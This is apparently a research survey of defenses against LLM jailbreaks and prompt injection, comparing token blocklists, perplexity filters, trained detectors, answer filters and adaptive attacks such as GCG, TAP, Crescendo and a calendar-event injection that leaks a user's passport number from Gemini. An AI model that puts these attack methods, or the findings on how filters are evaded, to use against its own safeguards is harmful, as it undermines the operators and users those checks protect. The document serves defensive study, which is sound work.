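The replies also became more similar to the human replies in the dataset. BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping phrases, rose from 31.9 to 39.2, presumably because the model had to produce something other than obscenities. Regenerating replies that GPT-4 rejected failed on this model, because in more than 80% of cases three further attempts produced nothing acceptable.

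The ban helps an ordinary model less. A Llama 3.1 model already had a toxicity score of 0.00 in these conversations, so the full ban couldn't lower it, but its BLEU score fell from 53.7 to 49.7. Its replies also used more varied words, which Lu and Lam count as an improvement. On another version of the dataset, BLEU barely changed, so the loss isn't consistent.

A token filter can block harmless words that share tokens with toxic ones. Suppose a tokenizer splits "bastard" into "bast" and "ard", and "mustard" into "must" and "ard". Banning both parts of the insult also prevents the model from writing "mustard" with its usual tokens. To limit this, Lu and Lam propose a list of allowed words, and their method takes a toxic word off the ban list if it shares any token with an allowed word. Every allowed word can therefore let toxic words through, as allowing "mustard" would also allow "bastard".

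Lu and Lam seem too optimistic in expecting the ban to hold even when a user tries to manipulate the model. Most words can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so the model could still spell a banned word with smaller tokens that aren't on the list. The bigger problem for jailbreaks is that dangerous instructions don't need unusual words. A model can explain how to commit fraud in polite language, but the experiment measured obscene language in replies to harmless messages.

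Tokens taken from attack prompts would make an even worse ban list for answers. They affect the model when they are in the prompt and may not appear in the answer at all. Banning brackets in the output would mostly prevent the model from writing code.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts already raises more false alarms than true ones when one prompt in 100 is an attack. Attacks may be much rarer than that. As an illustration, suppose the same filter checks 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks:

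true alarms = 1,000 × 90% = 900

false alarms = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged prompts, or about 8%, are attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 999 false alarms, and attacks would make up 47% of the flagged prompts. At 5%, the rate of the stricter perplexity threshold, there would be 49,950 false alarms, or more than 55 for each attack caught.

A long list makes false alarms harder to control because each entry adds its own. Suppose each entry occurs in one harmless prompt in 100,000. If the entries occur independently, 1,000 of them would flag about 1% of harmless prompts, and a full list of 10,000 would flag about 9.5%. An entry is worth including only if it catches attacks that the other entries miss.

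Sending matches to a slower check, rather than blocking them immediately, greatly reduces the number of harmless prompts blocked. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and its errors are independent of the filter's. Of the 10,890 prompts the filter flags at the 1% rate, the second check would block 810 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts. It would miss 90 attacks that the filter had flagged, but the service would run the slower check on only about 1% of its traffic. The two checks would probably share some mistakes, as different jailbreak judges do, so the true number of false blocks would be higher.

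### Whose text gets blocked

The false positive rate is an average over all users, but a token filter blocks harmless text from some groups much more often than from others. The tokens that Geiping and colleagues found most often in attacks on LLaMA-2 give a good idea of which groups would be blocked first.

Programmers would be the most obvious group affected. Brackets appear in nearly all code, so a list would have to use longer sequences of punctuation, but these also occur in code, formulas and tables. The token "springframework" appears at the top of many Java programs, where developers have to name the parts of the Spring framework they use. Web developers who load a code library from cdnjs would have the same problem. These users often paste long files into a prompt, and one matching line would block the whole request.

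Foreign words and proper names are rare in English text but common in other contexts. A Dutch speaker may well type "Mediabestanden", and a librarian may have good reason to ask about WorldCat, an international library catalog.

Such blocks may barely change the overall false positive rate. If 1,000 of the million prompts in the illustration contain Spring code, an entry for "springframework" would block all 1,000 but raise that rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

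Boreiko and colleagues found a similar effect when they translated their 300 harmful requests into other languages. Their perplexity filter rejected only one of the English requests, but far more in several other languages.

| Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
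| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| English | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |
| Korean | 0.0% |

The filter measures only how common the token pairs are, so it would probably reject harmless prompts in these languages about as often as it rejected the harmful requests. Boreiko and colleagues consider the rejection rates relatively low for most of the languages they class as having simpler word forms, which include French, German and Spanish. For a commercial service, though, rejecting more than a quarter of Spanish prompts would be unacceptable.

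The reference text was officially English only, which explains most of the pattern. Chinese and Korean probably passed the filter because Llama 2's tokenizer splits much of their text into single characters or smaller units, and pairs of these are not especially rare. A defender could add text in other languages to the counts or set a separate threshold for each language.

The equivalent precaution for a token list is to test each entry on harmless prompts and check the results separately for programmers, speakers of other languages and other groups. Bedrock has a suitable setting that reports matches without blocking anything. Google Cloud warns that its keyword blocking can lead to over-blocking, so a defender has good reason to run a new list in a report-only mode before using it to block requests.

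## Does a detector trained on collected attacks do better than a list?

A detector trained on collected attacks does better than a list when attackers vary a known trick, because it weighs the whole prompt and doesn't need an exact match. A good list also does well on the original attacks. Detectors can still miss most attacks of a kind they weren't trained on, and they often learn to rely on particular words, much as a list does, which causes false alarms.

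### Training a detector

Developers need two sets of prompts, attacks and harmless ones. The classifier gives each prompt a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the classifier to make a loss small:

loss for an attack = −log p

loss for a harmless prompt = −log(1 − p)

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the prompt is an attack and 2.3 if it is harmless. Many detectors start as language models already trained on large amounts of text, so developers only have to continue training them on the new examples (fine-tuning).

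The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks, because the classifier can learn any cue that separates the two sets. If most of the attacks contain the word "ignore" and few harmless prompts do, relying on that word alone lowers the loss, which leaves little training pressure to use the rest of the prompt.

Collected attacks also tend to be repetitive, so developers often have a language model write variants, for example by applying the same trick to a different harmful request. Variants can also add formats that are rare among the collected attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a detector of prompt injections on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers like, such as spreadsheet files, were rare in those datasets, so the researchers generated 435 more injections in 17 formats, including emails, web pages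 and log files.

The last step is to set a threshold, as with a perplexity filter, on harmless prompts that the classifier hasn't seen in training. If the sample has 20,000 prompts and the defender tolerates a false positive rate of 0.1%, up to 20 prompts can be allowed to score above the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on the 20 oddest prompts in the sample, and another sample could give a rather different one. Still, a defender can make a detector stricter or more lenient by changing one number, whereas adjusting a blocklist means deciding which entries to add or remove.

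### A list and a classifier built from the same attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct comparison in *Rapid Response*, because they built both kinds of defense from the same few attacks. They wanted to know how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only one or a few examples.

They used six attack strategies and prepared a held-out variant of each, to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak after a developer blocks it.

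| Strategy | Original attack | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | Also distorts or translates some words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label instead of a refusal | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of compliance before the request | Uses more examples |
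| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The training attacks, the test attacks and the held-out variants each used 100 requests from AdvBench, with no request in more than one set. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, checked every prompt before it reached the target.

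For each strategy, another Llama model summarized an observed attack and then wrote 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests. Some of the imitations were bad. In one, the model was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked for a household device that warns the community of an emergency. The sizes of the training sets suggest that such failures stayed in the training data, labeled as attacks.

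Peng and colleagues built five defenses from this material:

- Regular expressions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each attack and each imitation. A program rejected patterns that missed their attack, ran too slowly or matched a known harmless prompt, and Claude had up to five tries. The filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one surviving pattern.
- A fine-tuned classifier. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on about 6,000 attacks (5,000 for GPT-4o) and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then set its threshold so that the system refused as many training prompts as before.
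- A simpler classifier. It used embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that summarize a whole prompt.
- Examples in the prompt. Llama Guard 2 received the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt, without any retraining.
- A defensive reminder. Claude wrote text that the system added to the user's prompt to make the target model more careful.

With one observed example per strategy, both the regular expressions and the fine-tuned classifier lowered the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold. The classifier reduced success rates by 99.6% on average for these attacks and by 93.6% for held-out variants. Of every 500 attacks that would have worked without the classifier, about 2 originals or 32 variants would still work. The regular expressions also stopped some variants, but their performance dropped much more than the classifier's.

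This result is to be expected, because a pattern written for one cipher won't match text in another, while a classifier can learn that long encoded passages are suspicious in general. The regular expressions were a strong version of a list, since a capable model wrote them and checked them against thousands of imitations. Tokens copied straight from an attack log would probably do worse.

Most of the classifier's advantage seems to come from the imitations. When the researchers repeated the observed attacks instead of generating new ones, the original attacks and variants succeeded 12% of the time on average against the fine-tuned classifier, compared with about 1.3% when they generated 1,000 imitations per strategy. Imitations also improved the regular expressions, but only halved the attacks' success rate. Without imitations, the defensive reminder did better than both the classifier and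 the regular expressions.

All five defenses made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though the fine-tuned classifier added very few refusals. The test somewhat favored the classifier because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues think that part of the improvement came from fitting the classifier to this collection. They used a version without inappropriate content, so the test gives little evidence about refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

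The attackers in this study didn't know which defense they faced. They could also get past the original Llama Guard 2 with instructions aimed at the classifier, since it is a language model that follows instructions. The approach also depends on somebody noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single unsafe answer could cause serious harm.

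### Trigger words that detectors learn

Training a detector on attacks can lower their success rate but also raise false alarms. Zhu and colleagues retrained two toxicity classifiers, DistilBERT and Detoxify, on the altered toxic comments they had collected for TaeBench. They also tested the classifiers on harmless comments that a program had altered until a classifier labeled them toxic.

| Classifier | Added training data | Attack success | Altered harmless comments flagged |
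|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT | Unfiltered attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| DistilBERT | Filtered attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT | Filtered attacks and altered harmless comments | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify | Unfiltered attacks | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Detoxify | Filtered attacks | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify | Filtered attacks and altered harmless comments | 22.9% | 4.0% |

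Adding attacks to the training data made both classifiers much harder to fool, but it also made them flag many more of the altered harmless comments. Adding altered harmless comments, repeated often enough to balance the altered toxic ones, removed most or all of the extra false alarms and reduced detection only slightly. The classifiers' overall accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Filtering removed more than two thirds of the collection but made little difference. With equal amounts of data, DistilBERT did two percentage points better on the filtered attacks, and Detoxify did no better. A repository meant only for training a detector may therefore work even with a fair number of bad entries. Zhu and colleagues describe the results as robustness to unseen attacks, but they don't mention holding out any of their 25 attack recipes from training, so the test probably covers new comments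 but not new methods.

Li and Liu studied false alarms in prompt injection detectors. One detector, ProtectAIv2, flagged a harmless question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code. The researchers examined the detector's attention and found that it gave extreme weight to the word "ignore". They call this problem over-defense.

To measure it, they built a test called NotInject, and their first step was to collect trigger words. They ranked all words by frequency in harmless prompts and again in injections, and then compared the ranks:

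rank difference = rank in harmless prompts − rank in injections

If a word ranked 5,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in injections, the difference would be 4,950. This rank difference is a cruder measure than the log-odds ratio, because a few extra occurrences can move a rare word up by thousands of places. Li and Liu therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove irrelevant candidates and asked three people with security expertise to score the rest, which left 113 words.

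GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences that used these words. NotInject has 339 of these sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked by hand that every sentence was harmless.

Four open-source detectors (ProtectAIv2, Meta's PromptGuard, and one each from Deepset and Fmops) wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score, so NotInject is useful only alongside a test on real attacks. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial detector LakeraGuard did well on NotInject but missed more attacks.

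To correct a detector's bias against particular words, Li and Liu test it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, after the first round of training. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flags reveals a bias. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, and add those sentences to the training data.

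The resulting detector, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. Li and Liu report that this was 30.8% better than the best other open-source detector and similar to GPT-4o. The comparison may favor InjecGuard, though, because the same model wrote both the extra training sentences and the test sentences, and both sets use one to three suspicious words per sentence, so sentences from real users would be a harder test.

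The method suggests that developers can use a trigger collection to train a detector rather than to block the listed words. They can put the words into harmless sentences and train the detector on those, so that it learns that the words alone don't prove a prompt is an attack.

### Keeping a detector up to date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated. Its data cover February to December 2023 and consist of 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 were built from templates on a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favoring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request.

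They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the following months. The share of attacks it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Next, they retrained the detector every week, either with correct labels from people or with its own labels. In the second method, called self-training, the current detector labels each week's new prompts, and the program adds them to the training data as if those labels were correct.

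| Training | Attacks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 99.7% |

Out of 1,000 attacks, the fixed detector would miss about 42 and the self-trained one about 3. The gap is clear even though the fixed detector's result varied by about two percentage points between runs.

Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. The previous week's detector could label almost all of the new prompts correctly, so its labels were nearly as good as human ones. If the detector had missed an unfamiliar attack, the program would have stored it as harmless and trained the next version on that mistake.

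Self-training also depended on how much labeled data it started with. With one week of data instead of a month, it could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 99.8% for retraining with human labels. To save computation, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. At a 1% false positive rate, this detector caught 97.8% of attacks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without any retraining.

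The 99.7% figure comes from a rather easy test. Piet and colleagues included only single messages written by people, left out jailbreaks designed for one particular request, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The voting website supplied only 76 different templates, so most of the test attacks repeated wording that the detector might already have seen.

A list might also have done well on these data. While preparing the forum prompts, the researchers used regular expressions for stock phrases to find 318 likely jailbreaks, and 223 of them were real. They didn't test a list as a defense, so the study shows that retraining helps but not whether a classifier was necessary.

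### Attack families missing from the training data

Piet and colleagues also tested their detector on two automated attacks that were not in its training data, GCG and AutoDAN. They combined 24 GCG suffixes and 32 AutoDAN strings with 50 harmful requests. The detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts, whereas it had caught 99.7% of the human-written jailbreaks. Among only the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts.

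All of these prompts contained openly harmful requests, so the detector should have caught far more of them if it had mainly learned to recognize dangerous topics. It had probably learned the wording and style of the 2023 templates instead. Against GCG suffixes, it was not much more useful than a list of stock phrases from those templates would have been.

The researchers built a second system for new kinds of attack, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. It works in four steps:

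1. A moderation program checks the model's answer, and only prompts with harmful answers go further.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

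Swapping requests helps distinguish a reusable jailbreak from a request that the model failed to refuse. On prompts that drew harmful answers, this system caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of effective jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, a worse result than the trained detector's. It also runs after the model has answered, so it is better suited to finding new entries for a repository than to blocking attacks. Many of its misses happened because GPT-4o-mini couldn't separate a gibberish suffix from the request.

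Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for features that successful jailbreaks might share inside the model. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes used the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

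When all the attack methods appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models (random guessing would give 50%), but stayed between 74% and 79% on Ministral-8B, which has had no specific safety training.

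Random guessing may be too weak a baseline for these results. The held-out sets seem to include all 300 attempts with a given method, and on one Llama model no method succeeded more than 14% of the time. A probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on that model.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt. The probes had detected something real about the methods in their training data, because the researchers could use them to change the models' behavior. When the researchers shifted the models' internal state in the direction that one type of probe associated with failed attacks, average compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. The researchers acknowledge that a feature shared by all attack methods might exist in a form that these probes can't detect.

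This is only indirect evidence about detectors, since predicting whether an attack will work differs from recognizing one. Two attacks could look equally suspicious but succeed for different reasons. Together with the GCG and AutoDAN results, though, it suggests that a detector's performance on familiar attack methods is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

### Examples generated from written rules

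Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, mainly on examples generated from written rules instead of attack logs. These rules, called a "constitution", describe in ordinary language what the system should allow and block. A language model uses them to write large numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and answers. It also translates these examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompts and another checks the model's answers.

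This approach reduces two of the problems with collected attacks. Developers can generate examples of a harm before anyone has logged an attack that produces it, along with harmless examples on the same subject. A classifier trained on both dangerous and ordinary chemistry questions can't separate them by the word "chemical" alone. Checking the model's answers also helps when an attack's wording is new, because the harmful content may still be recognizable.

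Anthropic, which developed the classifiers, tested them on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts and reported that they lowered the success rate on a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to answer rose by 23.7%. Attack collections are still useful as a source of attack styles, but somebody has to keep adding new styles because, as Piet and colleagues point out, the system doesn't address changes in jailbreaks over time.

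### Filters on both sides of the model

An attack that fools the model may still fail if filters check both the prompt and the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters this way in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, using ten attacks on seven models. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, which they wrote or collected.

Their main measure is the pass rate, the share of attack attempts in which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes attempts that the model refused, because a refusal contains nothing harmful for an answer filter to flag. A high pass rate is therefore not always a danger, though few attacks can get through when it is low.

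The table gives results for four of the attacks on GPT-4o, including CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task. The first column is the attack success rate without a filter, and the others are pass rates. GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients, checks only prompts. The researchers used OpenAI's o3, a general model, as a filter.

| | No filter | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
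|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| TAP | 41% | 35% | 28% | 63% | 21% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 23% | 4% | 48% | 3% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | – | 5% | 6% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

For each attack in the table, at least one filter let few attempts through, and Xin and colleagues found the same for nearly all the attacks they tested. They argue that earlier studies overestimated the threat by testing models without filters. But the filters had very different weaknesses. GradSafe caught almost every Crescendo conversation but no CodeChameleon prompts, while InjecGuard did roughly the reverse. Small differences in these results mean little, because some of the published figures contradict each other. For example, Xin and colleagues report that PromptGuard flagged 99% of the PAIR prompts for GPT-4o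 but also that 29% of them passed.

Filters caught disguised requests much more often when they checked the model's answers instead of the prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the CodeChameleon prompts but 59% of the answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. An answer filter can catch these requests without any examples of the attack, because the model has already turned the disguised request into readable text.

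PromptGuard, which Meta trained on attack examples, flagged nearly every attack prompt, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. Its threshold may partly explain the false positives. When Piet and colleagues set their own threshold using their 2023 data, PromptGuard caught 86.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The two tests used very different harmless prompts, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who installs such a detector should choose a new threshold using prompts from the service's own users.

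InjecGuard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts, which suggests that Li and Liu's remedy works outside their own test. But it flagged only 47% of the plain harmful requests, partly because its developers trained it to recognize injections rather than harmful subjects. Llama Guard, which was trained on categories of harmful content, flagged 96% of the plain harmful requests and, like InjecGuard, 6% of the harmless prompts.

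The best filter against attacks was o3, but it is expensive and slow to run on every message. Xin and colleagues report that it cost $9,600 per million conversations and took about 7 seconds for each, while Llama Guard took a few hundredths of a second. That makes o3 better suited to a second check on prompts that a cheaper filter has flagged.

The false positive rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they would probably be lower on everyday traffic. The mistakes resemble the ones in NotInject, except that the misleading words name dangerous topics. Filters flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Xin and colleagues attribute these errors to terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party", which suggests even large classifiers can behave like a keyword list.

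## Do filters and detectors still work when the attack is reworded?

Filters that match an attack's wording mostly stop working when someone rewords it. Trained detectors work better on reworded attacks, but many fail once an attacker searches for prompts that get past that specific detector. The best results so far come from defenses that check the model's response, because they depend less on the attack's wording.

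### Three tests of a defense

A claim that a defense blocks 99% of attacks means little without knowing where the attacks came from.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Copies of known attacks | The defense recognizes what is in the collection | Whether a change of wording gets through |
| Reworded | New versions written without regard to the defense | The defense responds to more than exact wording | Whether it withstands an attacker who can test against it |
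| Adapted | A search for versions that get past this defense | This search failed with this amount of effort | Whether a better or longer search would succeed |

A good result on repeated attacks is still somewhat useful, because people copy jailbreaks that others share publicly. But it is little evidence of how well a filter will stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each reworded attack has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who writes 100 versions has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one through.

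### Rewording 60 attacks

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, a small preprint from June, Maiorano (2026) measured how much rewording weakens a filter made of eight regular expressions. The study started from 60 attack templates: 20 jailbreaks, eight attempts to extract the system prompt, and 32 attacks targeting private data, the model's tools or the operator's budget. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each template five times, and Maiorano sent the originals and the 300 rewordings to five setups.

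| Setup | Originals blocked | Rewordings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 0 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Regular expressions only | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |
| Usage limits only | 0 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Regular expressions, usage limits and other controls | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |
| The same controls in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

The last two setups add little information, because they use the same regular expressions and their other controls don't check a prompt's wording. These expressions covered only jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt. The block rate fell from 20% (4 of 20) to 5% (5 of 100) for jailbreaks, and from 25% (2 of 8) to 0% (0 of 40) for extraction attempts.

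The low block rate on the original prompts may be the more important result. Earlier in the study, the same patterns stopped every jailbreak and system-prompt attack in a fixed set of 17 test prompts. A team that tested only on that set would have thought its filter was complete, but the filter missed four out of five jailbreaks in the larger set even before any rewording.

Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the trigger words in each original, which makes the test harder than ordinary paraphrasing but easier than a search that checks each version against the filter. The numbers are also small, and the five rewordings of each template aren't independent. Maiorano checked only 15 rewordings by hand to see whether they kept the original intent. If some had become harmless, letting them through was not an error.

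In a first run, the setups with usage limits appeared to block at least 98% of the prompts, but only because the test exceeded a limit of five requests per second. After Maiorano slowed the test down, the rates dropped to those in the table.

In the setup with a real model, Maiorano found that Gemini's safety training added no measurable protection beyond the regular expressions. But the test identified refusals by a fixed phrase from the filter's own message, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

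Classifiers can do much better on this kind of test, as the fine-tuned classifier of Peng and colleagues did on their held-out variants.

### Searching with most tokens banned

Banning tokens leaves the attacker with a smaller vocabulary. Geiping and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller vocabulary in 2024, though not as a defense, by restricting GCG to certain groups of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. The table shows the success rates of example strings for two goals, getting the model to reveal its system prompt and getting it to promise a refund. ASCII tokens use only the basic characters of an English keyboard.

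| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens | Share of vocabulary banned | System prompt revealed | Refund promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 21% | 69% and 73% | 91% to 100% |
| Words only | – | – | – | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 81% | 82% | – |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 95% | 80% | 9.75% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 98% | 63% | – |

Banning tokens can badly weaken one attack and leave another almost unaffected. With 95% of the vocabulary banned, the search still found a string of symbols that did well at revealing the system prompt. The refund string made from the same symbols mostly failed, possibly because the successful refund strings contained pieces of the intended answer, such as words about bank details, which symbols can't supply.

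These are single strings on one model from 2023, so the differences between rows may partly reflect luck in the search. The success rate measures how much of the target text appeared in the model's answers, averaged over 50 answers, so 80% doesn't mean that four out of five attempts fully succeeded. Neither goal is a jailbreak, although the paper also includes one made only of non-alphabetic symbols.

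The system-prompt attacks did succeed less often when the researchers removed brackets and programming terms or allowed only English words. With still smaller vocabularies, such as 64 invisible characters, the researchers had trouble finding any realistic attacks, but a chatbot that accepted so few tokens would be useless.

A realistic blocklist would ban far fewer tokens. If a defender bans 1,000 of the 32,000 tokens, the share of all 20-token strings that contain no banned token is:

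(31,000 / 32,000)^20 ≈ 0.53

So about 53% of the possible strings remain. This doesn't show how many effective ones remain, because the banned tokens may be unusually useful to attackers, or other tokens may work equally well. The non-alphabetic vocabulary permits only about one in 10^26 of all 20-token strings, but that is still about 10^64 strings. Because the share of strings left by a ban is a poor guide to whether a search will succeed, the search has to be run again to find out.

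### Forbidding a single word

A defense can fail because its developers described unsafe answers badly, or because the system doesn't reliably follow a good description. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, call these two parts of a defense definition and enforcement. To test enforcement alone, they chose an unambiguous definition in which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple".

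Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make, and trained three small open models from 2023 to avoid the word. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every test question. When GCG suffixes were added to the questions, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

The researchers then tried several defenses on top of this training. The table gives the share of test questions on which the system avoided the word, as a range across the three models.

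| Added defense | Suffixes not adapted to it | Attacks adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 10 attack suffixes | 100% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Showing the model four example refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Filtering by perplexity | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |

Training on collected suffixes is similar to what a trigger repository would make possible. It fully protected against ten new suffixes, because these were found by searching against the model before this training. When the researchers searched again against the retrained models, the protection almost disappeared.

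One of the retrained models resisted the new search surprisingly well until the researchers changed how they ran it. If they had stopped before making that change, they would have reported a robust defense.

The added training did make attacks require more computation. On one model, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps before any training, at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after the training to avoid the word, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the training on suffixes. This could help against an attacker with little computing power. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights and which defense is in use. That is realistic for an open model, but an attacker would probably know less about a commercial one.

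Searching the answer for the word "purple" enforces the rule perfectly, and this was the only kind of defense in the study that held up. The result suggests that developers should apply a clear rule to the answer instead of trying to predict from the prompt whether the model will break it.

Real harms have no such clear rule. One trained model answered the question about red and blue by describing a color between the two. That answer passes the word filter, although any reader knows it means purple. If the developer wanted to suppress the idea and not just the word, the definition failed even though enforcement worked.

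Kim and colleagues found the same problem in safety benchmarks. On a test of toxic language, they removed every answer that the benchmark's own scoring program labeled toxic. This lowered the toxicity of five models, which had ranged from 32% to 92%, to zero without changing their reading-comprehension scores. The result is circular because the filter and the benchmark used the same definition of toxicity.

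A worse definition can make a filter reject too many answers. When the researchers used the HarmBench classifier as an answer filter on the reading test, it rejected 64.3% of a Llama-2 model's answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Answer filters can also cause delays, because the service can't safely display text it hasn't checked.

### Attacks adapted to Gemini's defenses

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.0. Their paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tests eight defenses against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. An attacker hides an instruction in a calendar event, and the user asks Gemini to summarize the event. The attack succeeds if Gemini writes the user's passport number into the event, where the attacker can read it. The paper calls the whole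 hidden instruction a trigger, which is far more text than a trigger token.

They used three automated attacks: a version of TAP, one in which a model improved prompts using a second model's criticism, and one that added random tokens, much like GCG. For each defense, they ran the attacks once against the undefended model and once with the defense in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, which was 100% without a defense.

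| Defense | Best attack from the undefended model | Best attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini judges the text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
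| Second model compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Second model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adapted version did at least as well as the old one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. Shi and colleagues suspect that it did worse in the other eight because some defenses give the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. An attacker can use either version, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the risk. The perplexity filter, for example, let through almost everything from the best old attack, although its threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate.

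Adapting the attacks was not very difficult. TAP took between 540 and 3,780 queries to find its best prompt, depending on the defense. The researchers estimated that attacking the undefended model would cost less than $10.

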